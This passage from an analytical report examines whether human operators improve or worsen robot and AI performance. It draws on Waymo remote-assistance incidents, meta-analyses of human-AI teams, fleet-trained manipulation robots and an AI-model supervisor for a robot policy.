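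An average is also a poor guide to the worst days. If each car requested help once an hour and each answer took an agent 30 seconds, about 25 of the 70 agents would be busy on average. But if 1,500 cars requested help at once, the last would wait almost 11 minutes.

A car that stops to wait for help may be safe itself but still endanger other people. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed the answers, which added to the congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that more than 1,500 of the cars stalled at intersections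 or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo vehicles delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the power cut, it began giving the cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The rule for asking takes into account the burden of interrupting an agent. That burden rose because so many cars were sending requests at once, but the cars did not adjust for it.

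A prompt answer can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). Nobody was hit. Stopping was correct, so this looks like a case in which the agent spoiled the car's correct decision after a request for help. But other Waymo cars had also passed stopped school buses in Austin, and the preliminary findings do not establish what this one would have done without an answer.

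## When the robot does better alone

If the Waymo car in Austin would have stayed behind the school bus without the agent's answer, that team did worse than its robot. People who argue for removing the human expect such cases with good robots. As a robot improves, its operator has fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to spoil, so an operator whose habits stay the same will eventually make the results worse. People also tend to under-use reliable aids, and Gombolay and colleagues' scheduling robot assigned work better when its human partners had no say. But operators might intervene less, or more accurately, as their robots improve, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

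### The average of many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI, such as chatbots. AI agents found the papers, decided which ones qualified and extracted the numbers, and they repeat the process as new studies appear. A second AI, from a different family of models, rechecked the figures from 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

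The studies measured performance in different units, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation on some test is 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points. In 2024 the same three researchers had published a conventional meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which covered experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. The two analyses share almost no studies, and they agree (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

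| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team compared with the human alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team compared with the better of human and AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

A g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI scored higher than about 70% of people without it. But the average team did worse than its better member would have alone. The intervals for 2024 and 2026 overlap, so we can't conclude that teams have become worse.

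The second comparison rests on much less evidence than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, included a score for the AI alone. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the loss from 0.35 to 0.20, but the effect is still clearly negative. Using the higher-scoring partner as the baseline also biases the comparison slightly against teams, because that partner may have scored higher by luck. For two equally good partners, each measured with 50 people's worth of data, this bias would raise the baseline by about 0.08, which is too little to explain the result.

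A team can do worse than its better partner and still outperform its robot, because the better partner may be the human. In the 2024 analysis, the team outperformed both partners when the human was the better one (g = +0.46). When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people working with an AI did better than the AI alone on one task and worse on another. Both tasks used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People who sorted photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People who looked for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four percentage points less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.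 That would explain why the losses appear where the AI is stronger than the person, as they did in all four of Campagner and colleagues' clinical failures.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. The losses are therefore mainly evidence about that arrangement. In the 2026 analysis, teams showed more synergy when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task (p = 0.031).

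That finding supports dividing the work, but it does not show that the division caused the improvement. Researchers who divide a task probably choose one in which the human and the AI have different strengths, and such a pair might do well under any arrangement. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many features of the experiments, one at a time, without correcting for the number of tests. Twenty such tests would produce, on average, about one p-value below 0.05 by chance. The 2024 analysis can't show whether dividing the work helps, because only three of its experiments fixed the division of labour in advance. Their average was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. A proper test would keep the people, the AI and the task the same and change only who does what.

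### How much of this applies to robots

The 2026 analysis covers generative AI, not robots. It excluded simple classifiers and rule-based aids, so most of the detectors and planners in the experiments on search, farming and command would not have qualified. The 2024 analysis included older kinds of AI, and most of its results came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. An operator makes a similar choice when accepting or rejecting a detector's flags, so the losses probably also occur when an operator checks the reports of a detector that is better than they are.

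They carry over less well to a robot that has stopped moving. An AI model that answers a question always produces some answer, and the human can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A robot wedged in a doorway produces nothing more, so an operator who tries to free it can do little to worsen the result. Most of the human contribution in the Brisbane field test came from one narrow passage of this kind.

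### Robots that outperform their remote operators

Robots can now also outperform people at some physical tasks, at least when those people have to work through the robot. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), trained two-armed robots on five tabletop jobs. Each robot ran a policy, which is software that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Training had three stages:

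1. The policy learned to imitate human demonstrations. Its average success rate across the five jobs was 36.3%.
2. People watched the robots work and took over when something was going wrong, and the policy learned from what they did. The average rose to 81.0%.
3. The robots practised without human corrections and pooled their experience. When a run failed, the software looked for similar moments in successful runs, by any robot in the fleet, and trained more heavily on those. The average rose to 97.3%.

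For comparison, six people did the same jobs by remote control, each attempting every job 20 times. The policies attempted each job 120 times, on two robots that had not been used to collect training data.

| | Remote operators | Policy after human corrections | Policy after fleet experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 90.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 82.5% | 85.8% | 98.3% |
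| Unplugging a phone and plugging in its charger | 71.7% | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 83.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone into its box | 75.0% | 79.2% | 98.3% |
| Average | 80.7% | 81.0% | 97.3% |

Human corrections brought the robots to about the level of the human operators, and fleet experience took them 16.7 points above it. The operators varied in skill (one packed the phone in 5 of 20 attempts, two others in 19), but even the best of the six succeeded in only 88 of 100 attempts across the five jobs. They would surely have done better with their own hands, but a robot's operator can usually act only by remote control, so that is the right comparison here.

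The study found that the robot alone outperformed the human alone. Nobody supervised the final policies or took over from them during the test, so we can only estimate how much a human teammate would have helped or hurt the robot's performance.

### What a takeover is then worth

Suppose an operator takes over every run that is about to fail, and succeeds in 81% of the runs they take over, whatever the robot would have done. If the robot alone also succeeds 81% of the time, these rescues add about 15 percentage points to the team's success rate. Taking over all the other runs as well would lose the same 15 points, so the team would still match the robot. If the robot alone succeeds 97.3% of the time, an operator who takes over only the failing runs adds about 2 points, and the team does worse than the robot if the operator also takes over more than about one in nine of the runs that would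 have succeeded.

Even that estimate is probably generous, since a person who takes over partway through has to start from whatever position the robot is in. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, studied takeovers by eight people, all familiar with remote control, who supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. They scored each movement by how soon a well-trained reference program could finish the task after it. After a person's movement in a full demonstration, the program would have needed about 1.9 times as many steps to finish as after the best available movement. After a movement during a takeover, it would have needed about 3.2 times as many.

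People mostly stepped in at a sensible time, when the robot had stopped making progress. But the human's movement was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, and 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal. The scoring is somewhat unfair to people, because the reference program may score a sound method too low if it differs from the program's own, such as grasping an object from the other side. However, these robots were still learning, and one that had finished learning would be harder to improve on.

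Other roboticists have begun to design for this. *ROVE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, treats human takeovers as a mix of good and bad examples instead of assuming the person was right.

### What people still do for the robots

A robot that no longer gains from takeovers may still owe its ability to earlier ones. The fleet's third stage started from policies that human corrections had taken from 36.3% to 81.0%, and the researchers did not try to skip that step. (Corrections are no guarantee of progress, however. With only one robot and one operator, they lowered the success rate for assembling a stool from 63% to under 2%, perhaps because the policy adapted too closely to that one robot and person. Pooled experience can backfire too: with a fleet of only eight robots, it lowered the rate for the same job from 82% to 75%.)

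People also kept the third stage running. In the largest session, 96 robots made 9,834 attempts at packing phones in one working day. Operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure, put the objects back, and watched for danger. The robots had 30 breakdowns, some of which needed a person to restart or repair a robot. When the operators went to lunch, the whole fleet stopped for an hour. The robots worked without human corrections but still depended on people, so a company that dismissed its operators because of the 97.3% figure would still need someone to do this other work.

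Some of this work may also pass to machines. Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, built a system in which an AI model repeatedly trains, tests and improves a robot's policy with no operator present. In the one series of policies that Yu measured, the AI model did not choose better versions than a human did. According to research cited in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), evaluation and the choice of research direction are the lasting human bottlenecks. A robot can learn to pack a phone more reliably through practice, but in the fleet study people chose the job and wrote the rules for judging success.

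The 97.3% doesn't measure how well a robot does in a situation its fleet has never seen. All five jobs took place on a table, with known objects and a fixed procedure, so the operators had no chance to use knowledge that the robots lacked. An operator in a collapsed building often has such knowledge.

### Does the supervisor have to be human?

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and Soul*, gave the supervisor's job to a general-purpose AI model, GPT-6 Astra. Their system, RoboHarness-Zero, supervises a robot's existing policy without retraining it. They tested it mainly with a policy called Xiaomi-Robotics-1, in 200 simulated kitchen scenes. By their estimate, 43% of that policy's failures came from choosing the wrong object or losing track of the steps, which are mistakes that a supervisor can correct without being good at moving an arm. Supervision works like this:

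1. The policy receives the full instruction and controls the robot.
2. About every eight seconds of simulated motion, the supervisor checks the camera images for progress on the current step. If there is progress, it leaves the robot alone.
3. If progress has stalled, or the robot is going for the wrong object, the supervisor rewords the instruction.
4. After two failed physical attempts at the same step, or sooner after a serious error, the supervisor can move the robot itself for a limited time. It then returns control to the policy.

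In one scene, the robot had to put a tool for peeling a cucumber on a cutting board, but it picked up a knife. The supervisor reworded the instruction to name the green-handled peeler, and the robot still delivered the knife. The supervisor then moved the gripper to the peeler, and the policy completed the task from there.

Alone, the policy succeeded in 115 of the 200 scenes (57.5%). With the supervisor it succeeded in 141 (70.5%). The supervised robot kept 104 of the 115 successes, or 90%, and rescued 37 of the 85 failures, or 44%. Shen and colleagues rearrange the break-even condition to give the share of existing successes that a supervisor must keep:

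share kept ≥ 1 − rescue rate × (1 − *a*)/*a*

where *a* is the success rate of the robot alone. At 57.5%, a supervisor that rescues 44% of failures needs to keep only 68% of the successes, so there was plenty of room for mistakes. With a policy that succeeds 95% of the time, the same supervisor would have to keep about 98%. If it still kept only 90%, it would lower the success rate from 95% to 88%, and it would do harm with any policy above about 82%. So replacing the person with a machine doesn't avoid the problem of supervising a strong robot.

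A supervised robot can keep more than 90% of the successes it would have had alone. On simple tasks, where the policy alone succeeded 82% of the time, the supervised robot kept 97% of those successes, and the success rate rose to 86%. With four weaker policies, it kept 58 of 59 successes, and in 54 of those 58 runs the supervisor changed nothing. Designers can build software that leaves a working robot alone, but operators seem to learn to do this slowly. In Brisbane, it took them three days of watching the robots cope.

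Some of the rescues and losses were luck. As a control, Shen and colleagues repeated the original instruction to the robot every eight seconds, with no AI model involved. The robot succeeded in 113 scenes, almost the same total as before, but it failed in 19 that it had solved the first time and solved 17 that it had failed. A supervisor who contributed nothing could therefore appear to have rescued 17 runs. In the control, the robot also failed in all 11 scenes that it had lost under supervision, so the supervisor may not have caused those losses. Studies that count how often a human operator rescues a moving robot need a similar control.

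No person supervised the same robot, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-6 Astra was better or worse than a human at the job. But it does make a human supervisor harder to justify. If software can supervise the robot, the robot scores 70.5% without a human, rather than 57.5%, and a human has to improve on the higher score. In 48 scenes the robot failed both with and without the software supervisor. The last obstacle was physical, such as a missed grasp, in 25 of those scenes and a wrong decision in 13. A skilled remote operator might rescue some of the physical failures.

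A human supervisor may have other advantages over an AI one. Two machines tend to share more errors than a person and a machine do, so an AI supervisor may overlook the same things as the policy. The AI supervisor tested here was also slow. An average run needed 71 requests to the AI model, and waiting for the answers took 87% of the running time. The simulated kitchen paused during these waits, but a real pan would have kept heating. Shen and colleagues have not yet tried the system on a physical robot.

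### Reasons to keep a person involved

The average loss is a poor predictor of how any particular team will perform. In the 2026 comparison of teams with their better partner, about 94% of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. Those differences can be as large as the gap between the bird and hotel-review experiments. A rescue service would learn more from testing its own robots with and without its own operators than from the average of 54 experiments on chatbots and similar systems. But it should not assume that its team is an exception, especially if the robots are already better than the people.

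Vaccaro and colleagues raise a stronger objection to their own result, which is that a less accurate team may be preferable if the human prevents a few very serious errors. Most experiments are too small to detect such rare errors. The final policies in *Learning from Fleet Experience* had 600 test runs in all, and a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs has a 55% chance of never appearing in 600.

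The difficulty with this reply is that rare failures are the ones operators are most likely to miss. Even if a failure would be terrible, the person watching might not prevent it. Researchers could test this by staging dangerous failures at long, irregular intervals and counting how many the operators stop in time. Without such a test, researchers can count the ordinary runs that operators spoil but can only guess how much operators would help in an emergency.

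Finally, a society may want a person in charge even when the robot performs better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation. The team should then be compared with the human alone, because the robot alone is not an option. It is still useful to measure how much the human lowers the team's performance, since the design can reduce that loss. Someone who can only stop the robot has fewer ways to spoil a run than someone who can also steer it. *UniIntervene++* (2026) separates the two roles during training by having a learned program make the routine interventions while a person keeps an override as an independent safety layer.

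An override also needs someone with the time and information to use it. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* asks researchers to report what triggers an intervention, who has the authority to respond, and how quickly that person can act.
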